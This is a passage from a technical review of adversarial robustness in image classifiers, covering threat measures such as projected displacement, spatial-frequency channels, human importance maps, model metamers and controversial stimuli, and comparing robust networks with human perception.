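| Photograph of another class | 0.90 | 0.64 | 3.30 | 2.51 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
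| Brightness | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 2.07 |
| Frost | 0.58 | 0.44 | 2.31 | 2.40 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 0.53 | 2.53 | 2.19 |

Projected displacement gives the noise a threat well below 1, although its ℓ∞ size is almost the same as that of a different photograph. But it gives brightening a threat above 1, even though the brighter picture still shows a lionfish. Brightening raises most pixel values together, so it moves the picture towards any stored photograph that is brighter overall. DreamSim rates brightening correctly. Adding the mask also raises the blur's threat above 1.

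Noise gets a low threat because it spreads its length over all of a picture's dimensions, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Noise as long as the distance to another photograph typically moves the picture only about 1/388 of the way there. Even the best-aligned of 49,950 directions should give a threat of only about 0.02. The lionfish's 0.51 is higher, probably because the program cuts off values that go out of range, which also washes out the contrast. So noise could hide the fish completely and still have a threat below 1. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that they did not design the measure to identify pictures unlike the data.

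The unsafe perturbations were also an easy test, because they were differences between photographs, and the measure stores directions from one photograph to another. An attacker could instead replace only the object and keep the background. Suppose a stored photograph shows a pineapple, and the pineapple accounts for a fifth of the squared ℓ2 distance between that photograph and the goldfinch picture. Copying only the pineapple into the goldfinch picture gives ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ = 0.2 × ‖x̃ − x‖₂², and so a threat of 0.4. Unless another stored photograph gives a higher threat, the model allows this change at a threshold of 1.

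With a mask around the changed area, the published formula still gives a threat of 0.4, so the pineapple isn't excluded. If the program also measured the distance inside the mask, the threat would be 2 and the pineapple would be excluded. The difference between the formula and the example therefore changes the result for the case that motivated the approach.

### Retesting robust classifiers

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. The first column of results uses an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255, four times the standard ImageNet limit. The other columns allow only perturbations inside this ball that also meet a limit on projected displacement.

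| Classifier | ℓ∞ ball | With projected displacement | With the mask | With class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

The new set is a subset of the ball, so true robust accuracy cannot fall, whichever perturbations the new limit removes. Reducing the ball's radius to 8/255 would also raise the scores. The researchers interpret the higher scores as a sign that the limit removes unsafe perturbations, but to support this they would need to show people the excluded images, or compare the result with a plain ball that excludes equally many successful attacks.

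Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculated how vulnerable linear classifiers are to attacks that preserve the true label. They found different patterns from those in ordinary robust error. Counting only label-preserving attacks can therefore change the conclusions, but the evaluator has to know which attacks preserve the label.

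The limit on projected displacement in this test was also 16/255, or about 0.063, far below the theorem's limit of 1. A limit of 1 would usually have removed nothing. A perturbation within 16/255 can reach a threat of 1 only if some stored photograph differs from the tested one by less than about 0.125 per value on average. If the two differ by 0.3 at every value, the highest possible threat from that stored photograph is 0.42. The higher scores therefore come from a much stricter limit than the theory justifies.

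The attack was also weak. The researchers ran AutoAttack in the ordinary ball and then moved each result into the smaller set, which could make a successful attack fail even if the smaller set contained another that worked. The scores in the last three columns are therefore probably too high. Searching the smaller set directly would be a better test, and it is practical because the set is convex. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks often give lower and more accurate scores, and they invite others to develop them.

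The table contains evidence of the problem. Class-similarity weights of 1 or less can only raise the threat, so they shrink the allowed set, and true robust accuracy should stay the same or rise. Yet the scores of three classifiers fall by one percentage point, including ConvNeXt-L, which goes from 32% to 31%. If the program used the weights as defined, the unweighted attack missed some perturbations that fool the classifiers, because every perturbation in the smaller set is also in the larger one.

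Weak attacks may also explain why the mask changed the scores by no more than a point. Muthukumar and colleagues suggest that the attacks already fell mostly on the object. But an ℓ∞ attack usually spreads small changes across the whole picture, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) points out, while an ℓ2 attack can concentrate on the salient parts. In the masked version, only the ball limits background changes, so an attacker could use the full 16/255 there and change the object very little. AutoAttack was not set up to search for such perturbations. If the program then shrank each whole perturbation to fit the set, it would have weakened the background changes unnecessarily. The small differences are therefore weak evidence about whether the classifiers depend on the background.

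### Who decides which region matters

A mask around the object implies that the background should not affect the answer. That is sensible when an attacker controls the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that deliberately chosen backgrounds could make models fail up to 87.5% of the time, even when the models classified the foreground correctly. But backgrounds also help identify objects, and people use this context. A grey blur on open water is more likely to be a ship than a truck, and a classifier that must ignore every change to the water cannot use that clue.

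Some class labels, such as ImageNet's "seashore", describe what is usually the background. If a dog stands in the middle of a beach photograph with that label, a mask built from the central pixel will probably outline the dog. Changes to the sea and sand would then have zero threat, even though the sea and sand determine whether the label is right.

The important region of an image can also change with the task. In *Decoding face categories in diagnostic subregions of primary visual cortex*, participants judged the same 30 face images by expression in some runs and by gender in others. Turning a smile into a neutral mouth is unsafe in the first task but usually safe in the second. Projected displacement handles this better than a pixel norm or a general perceptual distance because its unsafe directions depend on the class labels. When the labels change from expressions to genders, the program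 stores different images as "other class", which changes the unsafe directions. An outline of the whole face would not reflect this change because it would be the same for both tasks.

The directions come from labelled photographs, and the masks from a program that outlines objects. None of these weights comes from measuring what people are sensitive to. An outline gives a dog's flank the same weight as its face, whereas people in ClickMe tended to choose the front or face of an object, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). The class-similarity version is indirectly linked to human perception through DreamSim, one of the three measures that determine its weights. The other two are pixel distance and a dictionary-like hierarchy of categories.

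Muthukumar and colleagues consider this independence an advantage. Their basic measure needs only labelled examples, so it can also work for images whose similarity even experts find hard to judge.

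## Which frequencies and regions people and networks rely on

Researchers can also measure directly which parts of a picture people need to recognise it. Some experiments test how fine the necessary detail is, and others test where in the picture it lies. Running the same tests on networks shows how closely their reliance matches people's, and whether adversarial training brings them closer.

### Critical-band masking

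The contrast sensitivity function describes which detail people can detect, but they may not need all of it to recognise an object. Critical-band masking finds the detail they need by masking one range of fineness at a time with noise. Strong noise stops people from recognising a dog only if it has the same fineness as the detail they rely on. The method began in hearing research, and vision scientists later used it to study how people read letters.

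Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used it to compare 14 people with 76 networks on photographs from ImageNet. The procedure has five steps:

1. Convert a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to grey and cut its contrast to 20%, so that strong noise doesn't push pixels past black or white.
2. Add random noise confined to one octave, a range whose highest frequency is twice its lowest.
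3. Have the observer pick one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", and find the noise strength at which accuracy drops to 50%.
4. Repeat for seven bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.
5. Convert each threshold to a sensitivity score and fit a bell curve to the scores.

The scores run from 0, where accuracy stays above 50% even under the strongest noise, to 4, where even the weakest noise lowers it to 50% or less. The fitted curve is the observer's spatial-frequency channel, and the channel's bandwidth is the curve's width at half its height. For example, if an observer scores 3 in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles, 1 in the bands at 14 and 112, and 0 elsewhere, the bandwidth is about 2.2 octaves.

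People's channel was 1.00 octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image, where light and dark stripes are two to four pixels wide. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches) to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as two to four times as wide as the human channel, though the widest is nearly six times as wide.

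The human figure is imprecise because the noise bands were an octave wide and an octave apart, so the method can't resolve a channel much narrower than that. Earlier masking experiments with letters gave a channel width of 1.6 octaves, plus or minus 0.7. By that estimate, the narrowest network channels would be close to the human range, but the widest would still be far outside it.

### Adversarial training widens the channel

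Ten of the networks were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the ℓ2 radius of their adversarial training, from 0 to 5. As the radius grew, accuracy under attack rose and accuracy on unaltered images gradually fell. The channel also tended to widen, although the network trained at radius 1 had the widest.

Training in a norm ball made networks' sensitivity to spatial frequency less like people's, leaving them easier to disrupt with coarse or fine noise that people can ignore. This is evidence against the view that such training makes a network's sensitivity human-like, although Robust CLIP's better agreement with people about which pictures look similar supports that view.

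Training a network to withstand small perturbations within an ℓ2 norm ball doesn't favour the frequency band people use, because ℓ2 length ignores how fine a pattern is. Photographs also have most of their contrast in coarse detail, which a small perturbation can barely alter, so the network may do well to use coarse detail that people don't need.

Some of the widening could be a side effect of the fixed 50% threshold. A network that names 95% of the faint grey pictures correctly without noise has to lose 45 percentage points to reach it, while one that names 60% correctly has to lose only 10. The weaker network will seem sensitive to noise in more bands, which widens the fitted curve. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so it could widen the measured channel in this way. Even without noise, only 20 of the 76 networks got more than half of the faint grey pictures right when Subramanian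 and colleagues fed them in without the usual rescaling of pixel values.

The correlations reported by Subramanian and colleagues don't support their suggestion that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Across all 76 networks, channel width did not significantly predict accuracy under attack. Among the adversarially trained networks, wider channels significantly predicted greater robustness. In that group, the channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness.

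Even a correlation in the hoped-for direction would not show what caused it. In the ResNet-50 series, a larger training radius changed both the channel and the robustness, so the link between them doesn't show what narrowing the channel alone would do. The same problem affects the study's result on shape bias, the share of conflicting pictures (such as the cat with elephant skin) that an observer labels by shape. Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias, and people had the narrowest channel and the most shape bias. But the networks also differed in design and training data. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would take further experiments.

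### Steering networks towards the human band

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, started with networks trained both to classify pictures and to produce activations resembling human brain responses to pictures. For each network, the responses came from one of seven regions of the visual cortex, and networks trained on responses from later stages of visual processing were more robust.

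To see which frequencies these networks relied on, Shao and colleagues attacked them and split the successful perturbations into frequency bands. When the size of a perturbation is limited, an attacker concentrates it where the network is most sensitive, so the network relies more on the bands that contain more of the perturbation's energy. They compared ten networks, seven guided by brain responses and three controls, with an ordinary one. Greater reliance on the human band went with greater robustness, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

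Next, the researchers trained new networks to favour chosen frequency bands. A picture can be broken down into gratings, each with a strength and a position. They kept every grating's strength but shifted the gratings outside the chosen band to random positions, which destroys the shapes those gratings would otherwise form. They did this to 30% or 50% of the training pictures, so the network had to recognise the objects in those pictures mainly from the intact band.

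| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness | Effect of training towards the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | Little change or a small gain |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | Not tried |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 | Robustness fell |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | Not tried |

Networks trained towards the band with the strongest correlation came to rely on it more, as intended, but became less robust. The drop in robustness was larger with 50% scrambled pictures than with 30%. Training that favoured both the human band and the coarsest detail also left networks less robust than ordinary training did.

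The pictures that preserved only coarse detail were just as unnatural as the scrambled ones but did no harm, so unnaturalness alone does not seem to explain the scrambled pictures' effect on training. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, and that the robustness comes from some other property of those representations.

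The experiment used a small network, ResNet-18, and only 50 ImageNet classes. It also increased reliance on the human band as measured by attacks, which is not the same as narrowing the channel as measured by masking. A network could rely more on the human band and still be easy to disrupt with noise outside that band. However, this is the closest test so far of Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion, and the result went against it.

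### Training that imitates infant vision

Training can also imitate how human vision develops. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) draws on decades of measurements of people's sight from birth to age 25. Its networks train first on blurred, nearly colourless, low-contrast pictures, and the pictures improve as training goes on. In the version that balances accuracy and shape bias, each pass through the training images represents two months of life, so training takes 150 passes. All tests use full-quality pictures.

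A formula sets the amount of blur from measured visual acuity. For a picture 224 pixels wide, it gives about 9 pixels of blur at 20/600 (seeing at 20 feet what a normally sighted adult sees at 600) and 0.3 pixels at 20/20. For contrast, the program splits the picture into its frequencies and deletes every component weaker than a threshold that falls with age. Unlike blur, this can keep a strong fine edge and remove faint coarse shading.

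On a dataset of 1.5 million images in 565 categories, the balanced version raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.83, compared with about 0.96 for adults. Its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points below the 62.99% achieved with ordinary training. A version tuned for accuracy reached 65.03%, with a shape bias of 0.70.

Robustness to attacks also improved, although the networks never trained on adversarial examples. Under the strongest version of the step-by-step attack that Mądry and colleagues use for training, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. AutoAttack, a harder test, would probably give a lower figure. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks similar to those in their training, but the developmental version was about twice as accurate when strong noise replaced scattered pixels with extreme values. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computing time.

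Lu and colleagues then trained networks with only some of the developmental changes.

| Developmental changes during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast was also the most important of the three for robustness. This fits reasonably well with what Shao and colleagues found. Blur, which mostly limits which frequencies reach a network, did little to increase shape bias. Deleting weak components at any frequency increased it much more, perhaps because strong components carry the outlines of objects. Order also mattered, as networks trained on the same range of picture quality in random order ended up with less shape bias.

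Networks can match people's accuracy or shape bias and still behave differently from them. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) measured how often people and networks confuse two categories more in one direction than the other, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. Training on distorted pictures brought the networks' overall score for these lopsided confusions into the human range, but people's confusions were lopsided for 71% of category pairs, compared with 50% to 58% for those networks.

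### Training on human importance maps

Unlike frequency tests, maps from the ClickMe game show where the useful detail is in each of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. An earlier version, Clicktionary, had a human partner rather than a network guess the object, and covers 200 more. For objects other than animals, players tend to choose the parts that show what the object is for, such as the spade of a shovel.

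Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks with people, and the closest network agreed with people 38% as much as people agree with one another. As a control, the researchers averaged all the ClickMe maps into a vague blob near the centre of the picture and used it for every photograph. This blob matched people better than about half the networks did.

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the maps, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

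loss = classification error + λ × Σₛ ‖ network's mapₛ − people's mapₛ ‖.

The network's map again records its sensitivity to each pixel, and λ sets how much the match matters. The sum runs over several scales s, from sharp to heavily blurred versions of the maps. Before comparing two maps, the program puts them on a common scale and sets everything below average to zero, so only the important regions count. (The full loss also has a standard term that keeps the network's weights small.)

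Harmonisation raised one vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet by 4%. A network might learn to produce human-looking maps without changing what its answers depend on, so a test that doesn't use the network's own map is more informative. Fel and colleagues gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels visible. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, though nobody had trained it to do so. An ordinary transformer needed more of the picture. This is good evidence that harmonisation changes what the network uses, although people playing Clicktionary still determined which pixels counted as "important".

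### Whether attacks fall on the regions people use

If a network relies on the same regions as people, an attacker should have to change those regions to fool it. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this on 283 networks, including 14 harmonised and four adversarially trained ones. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed each network's answer. They recorded the perturbation's length and how well its pattern matched the ClickMe map.

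More accurate networks needed larger perturbations to fool them, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation length. But those perturbations fell less on the regions people use, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and the match to those regions. The match was 0.38 for a network with 78.98% accuracy on ImageNet and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at 89.57%, whose perturbations fell slightly more on regions that people consider unimportant.

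Only large perturbations fooled the adversarially trained networks, and these perturbations matched the human maps moderately well. However, the networks were much less accurate on unaltered photographs. A harmonised ResNet-50 withstood perturbations about 60% as large as those its adversarially trained counterpart withstood, and was 14% more accurate. Attacks on harmonised networks matched the human maps best. In one example, the attack distorted only a monkey's face.

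Linsley and colleagues argue that such attacks are less dangerous because they should also make the picture harder for people to recognise. They inferred this from the maps and did not show the attacked pictures to people. A viewer could easily see that the face is distorted and still call the animal a monkey. The search for each perturbation also used only three steps per attempt. A longer search might find smaller perturbations, and could change the ranking if some networks are harder to search than others.

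### Noise on the object and noise behind it

A more direct way to test which regions a network uses is to damage them. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. They added noise either inside the outline or outside it and compared the damage. If a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is the average of the two, then

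relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

Suppose a network classifies 90% of images correctly when the background is noisy and 70% when the object is noisy. The average is 80%, and the largest possible gap at that average is 40 percentage points, between 100% and 60%. The actual gap is 20 points, so the score is 20 divided by 40, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that both kinds of noise do equal damage, and a negative score means that background noise does more. Dividing by the largest possible gap makes it fair to compare networks that differ in how well they handle noise overall.

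Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, well below ordinary ResNets, and the training radius made little difference. They seem to make more use of the background, since they also had among the largest losses when Moayeri and colleagues replaced it with plain grey. Wide frequency channels could explain the low scores, because a network sensitive to noise of every kind could be disturbed by noise in the background, but they would not explain the losses with plain grey, which adds no noise.

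*Noise or Signal* tested networks on objects moved onto new backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 82.3% right when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Adversarial training did not help close such gaps. Training on objects with random backgrounds closed them almost completely but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

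These results make sense because a norm ball contains only small perturbations, and none of them can replace the sea behind a ship with a field. Adversarial training therefore never penalises a network for relying on the sea. If the sea is a stable cue, the training may even reward relying on it, much as Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a large radius rewards using the wrong cues in handwritten digits. Moayeri and colleagues found that networks used water to classify ships, and ships were among the classes where background noise often did more damage than noise on the object.

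Moayeri and colleagues also mapped the regions that contributed most to each network's answer. These regions overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for all the networks, even though the networks differed greatly in the noise test. Comparing maps alone, as was done with ClickMe, can therefore miss differences in what networks rely on.

### Background reliance in a 2026 test

Networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted in other objects, ranging from ones closely related to the original to ones completely unrelated to it.

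Every network's accuracy fell as the object and background became less related, with a drop of 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related pairings. When the image contained no object, six representative networks still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Replacing the object's natural background with a plain or noisy one lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points.

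Bersch and colleagues based their measure of relatedness on how ten trained classifiers represent the classes, so "unrelated" classes are those the networks represent differently. The steady decline also appeared with measures based on several other vision networks, but not with one based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of categories. The test is recent, but many of the networks, such as ResNet-50 and CLIP, are several years old.

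One vision transformer misclassified some pictures even though many patches pointed to the right object. The network had found the object but lost that information when it combined the patches into one answer. Re-ranking the candidate answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the method. More human-like maps of important regions might not help with errors like these, because the network already has the information from the right region.

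People use backgrounds too, so a network that relied on the same features as people would not ignore backgrounds completely. To find out whether a network relies on them too much, researchers would need to show people the same pasted pictures and measure how far their accuracy falls.

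## Which images people and robust networks treat as the same

In an ordinary attack, researchers look for two pictures that look the same to people but that a network classifies differently. They can also look for two pictures that a network processes in the same way, then test whether people recognise the same object in both. The results seem to conflict, because adversarial training makes networks' responses more like people's, but their classifications still differ from people's on many pictures that people classify confidently.

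### Pictures that match inside a network

Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if a person cannot tell them apart. For example, two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They define a model metamer as a picture that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network.

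To make a metamer, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network's activations match those for a photograph. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of photographs matched each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the photograph. In the networks they tested, each stage uses only the output of earlier stages. Two pictures that match at one stage therefore match at every later stage, and the network has lost whatever distinguished them.

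About 20 people in each experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks but fell to near chance on those from the last stages, many of which look like noise. Neither training without labels nor training on pictures with misleading textures, which increases shape bias, solved the problem.

All five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison had more recognisable metamers than their standard counterparts, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not make metamers more recognisable. But metamers from the late stages of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice also makes them seem more recognisable than they are, because people can often pick the right category for a badly distorted picture.

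Greater robustness did not clearly make metamers more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few networks, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more would be significant, so a moderate link is still possible. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smooths its activations before discarding some of them, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the early visual cortex. The smoothing version's metamers were much more recognisable.

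When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Many of a network's invariances are therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of them. People might have individual invariances too, but nobody can make metamers for a person, because the method needs full access to the activations.

### Pictures that keep only the class score

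A metamer has to reproduce all of a photograph's activations at one stage of a network. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, kept only the network's score for a class fixed and looked for pictures as different as possible from a reference picture. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses an image generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. A program varies many such lists, keeps the most successful ones and repeats.

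The researchers measured the difference from the reference in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. Maximising the difference in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in the middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and in the deep layer it tended to change an object's pose or the number of objects. In one test on an adversarially trained network, the program moved pictures an average ℓ2 distance of 271, while the class score fell by about a third. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

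Twenty-five people then saw pictures of this kind for 50 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of noise, and chose among 12 categories. They recognised pictures made with the adversarially trained network far more often than those made with the standard one, but this advantage shrank as the layer in which the pictures differed from the reference got deeper. Among pictures made with the adversarially trained network, people did best on those that differed in the pixels and worst on those that differed in the deep layer. Among pictures made with the standard network, they did best on those that differed in the deep layer.

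Tausani and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not make a network's tolerance for more abstract changes easier for people to interpret. That may apply only to ℓ2 training. With an ℓ∞-trained network, the pictures stayed recognisable or became more so with depth, but that test used other robust networks as observers, not people. The generator also tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so the method probably misses much of the noise that a standard network would tolerate.

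### Changes designed on a robust network that also affect people

If people and robust networks are sensitive to the same changes, a change designed to alter a robust network's answer should alter people's answers too. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 10.

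They perturbed 224 by 224 pixel photographs by an ℓ2 length of up to 30, which changes a typical pixel value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. They estimated that random noise of that length does not affect what people recognise. The perturbations pushed the network either away from the right category or towards a chosen wrong one. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine kinds of animal.

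Perturbations designed on the standard network had almost no effect on people. At a length of 30, those designed on the network trained at radius 3 made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Someone guessing among nine categories would miss the original 89% of the time, so a perturbation that merely made the picture unrecognizable would produce about the same result.

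The results for perturbations aimed at a chosen category are better evidence. People picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. The simpler method of blending in part of a real photograph of the chosen category had no measurable effect at the same perturbation length. The network's perturbations were an efficient way to make a dog look like a bird or a crab. They also worked on animal photographs from outside ImageNet (51%), arbitrary pictures from the internet (55%) and pure noise (70%).

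People were less sensitive to the perturbations than a second robust network, which had the same design and training as the first but a different random starting point. People needed perturbations about twice as long to make errors at the same rate. The network trained at radius 1 predicted human perception less well than the one trained at radius 3, and ℓ∞-trained networks shifted people's answers significantly less than ℓ2-trained ones.

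A length of 30 is ten times the radius at which the best guide was trained. A perturbation of length 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, so we should expect some perturbation of length 30 to change what people see. Surprisingly, a network trained to keep its answer fixed in a much smaller ball can find such a perturbation for most photographs.

### Evidence from brain responses

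*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) made a similar comparison with brain activity, using existing brain scans of four people looking at photographs. It fitted a linear formula that used a network's activations to predict responses in brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. Standard and adversarially trained networks predicted the responses about equally well.

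McNeal and Ratan Murty then searched for perturbations that changed these predictions. At an ℓ2 length of 5, which was too small for viewers in a pilot test to notice, perturbations changed the standard networks' predictions much more than the adversarially trained networks' predictions. A perturbation designed on one standard network had little effect on the others, while those designed on adversarially trained networks transferred better. Larger perturbations designed on the adversarially trained networks changed pictures in ways that people could interpret. For example, perturbations designed to raise the predicted response of the face region made a picture look more like a face.

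The study included no new brain recordings, so it is unknown whether the real regions would respond as predicted. The stable predictions are also weak evidence of similarity to the brain, because adversarial training rewards stability.

Experiments on other primates provide more direct evidence. Reznik and colleagues cite two studies in which images designed on adversarially trained networks had the intended kind of effect on the visual cortex of non-human primates. One is *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025). They also cite Prince, Wang and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural responses than non-robust ones.

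### Pictures that divide robust networks

These studies all test whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people, and they mostly find that it does. Reznik and colleagues asked how close robust networks have come, using controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make two networks disagree. Earlier work on small images had found that people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. But Reznik and colleagues found that when two robust networks disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in the picture.

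To get recognisable pictures, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For networks f and g and two different classes A and B, a program looked for the picture x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

where f(A | x) is the probability that f assigns to class A. This sum is close to zero only if f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. The program could adjust 128 numbers that control the generator's output and two that set the mix of the two classes.

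The four networks were ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, all trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. They form six pairs. With eight classes, including "lion", "race car" and "container ship", there are 56 ways to assign a different class to each network in a pair. The researchers kept three pictures for each combination of network pair and class assignment, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 in total.

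Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, which gave ten judgements per picture. With no time limit, they chose between the two classes and rated their confidence. The table shows how often each network matched people's choices on the pictures designed to get different classifications from it and another network.

| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
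| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority choice of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average of 50% follows from the design, so it doesn't show that they do no better than chance where people largely agree. The two networks compared in each picture always give different answers and people have only two options, so each human response matches exactly one of the networks. Each network also appears in the same number of pictures, so the four percentages must add up to 200, as they do. Four networks that matched people on almost every other picture would still average 50% on these.

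The four networks could have scored very differently from each other. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real data, no network came close, and no pair departed significantly from an even split. So none of the four is much closer to people than the others, but these scores don't measure how close they are as a group.

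The same arithmetic applies when the analysis covers only pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the networks scored 45.3% to 54.5%. People had a clear answer for each of these pictures, so one of the two robust networks was clearly wrong. Such disagreements between networks were easy to produce, as the first eight runs per combination supplied 991 of the 1,008 pictures.

### Seventeen networks that the pictures did not target

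Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench give a fairer measure of the overall gap. They weren't used to make the pictures, so the design doesn't force their average to be 50%.

| Pair of observers | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks and a person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The networks did better than chance, but they agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. The networks also agreed with one another no more than with people, so they don't seem to share a single non-human way of classifying these pictures. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

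The choice of pictures probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers chose pictures that divided two robust networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Many of the 17 networks have similar designs and training, so these pictures may well be borderline cases for them too. They did not choose pictures that divide two people, which would presumably have lowered agreement between people as well. The 14-point gap therefore applies to pictures that are unusually difficult for networks, not to ordinary photographs.

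Among these 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. Correlations of the two agreement measures with robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy and network size ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. As with the metamers, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

All 21 networks in the study were adversarially trained, so the results don't show whether standard networks would have agreed with people more or less often on the same pictures. They also don't contradict the evidence that adversarial training helps.

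### How widely a network's classes spread

Controversial pictures reveal individual disagreements. Salvatore and colleagues used their searches from random noise to sample the entire set of pictures that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call its perceptual manifold. Their main measure of how widely the pictures spread is the participation ratio,

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

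where D is the number of pixel values and each λ is the variance of the pictures along one of D perpendicular directions. If the pictures vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, d is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is only about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

The earlier CIFAR-10 figures, about 10 for photographs and 3,060 for a standard network, come from this ratio. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring pictures, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, with about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50. CLIP's figure was just as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

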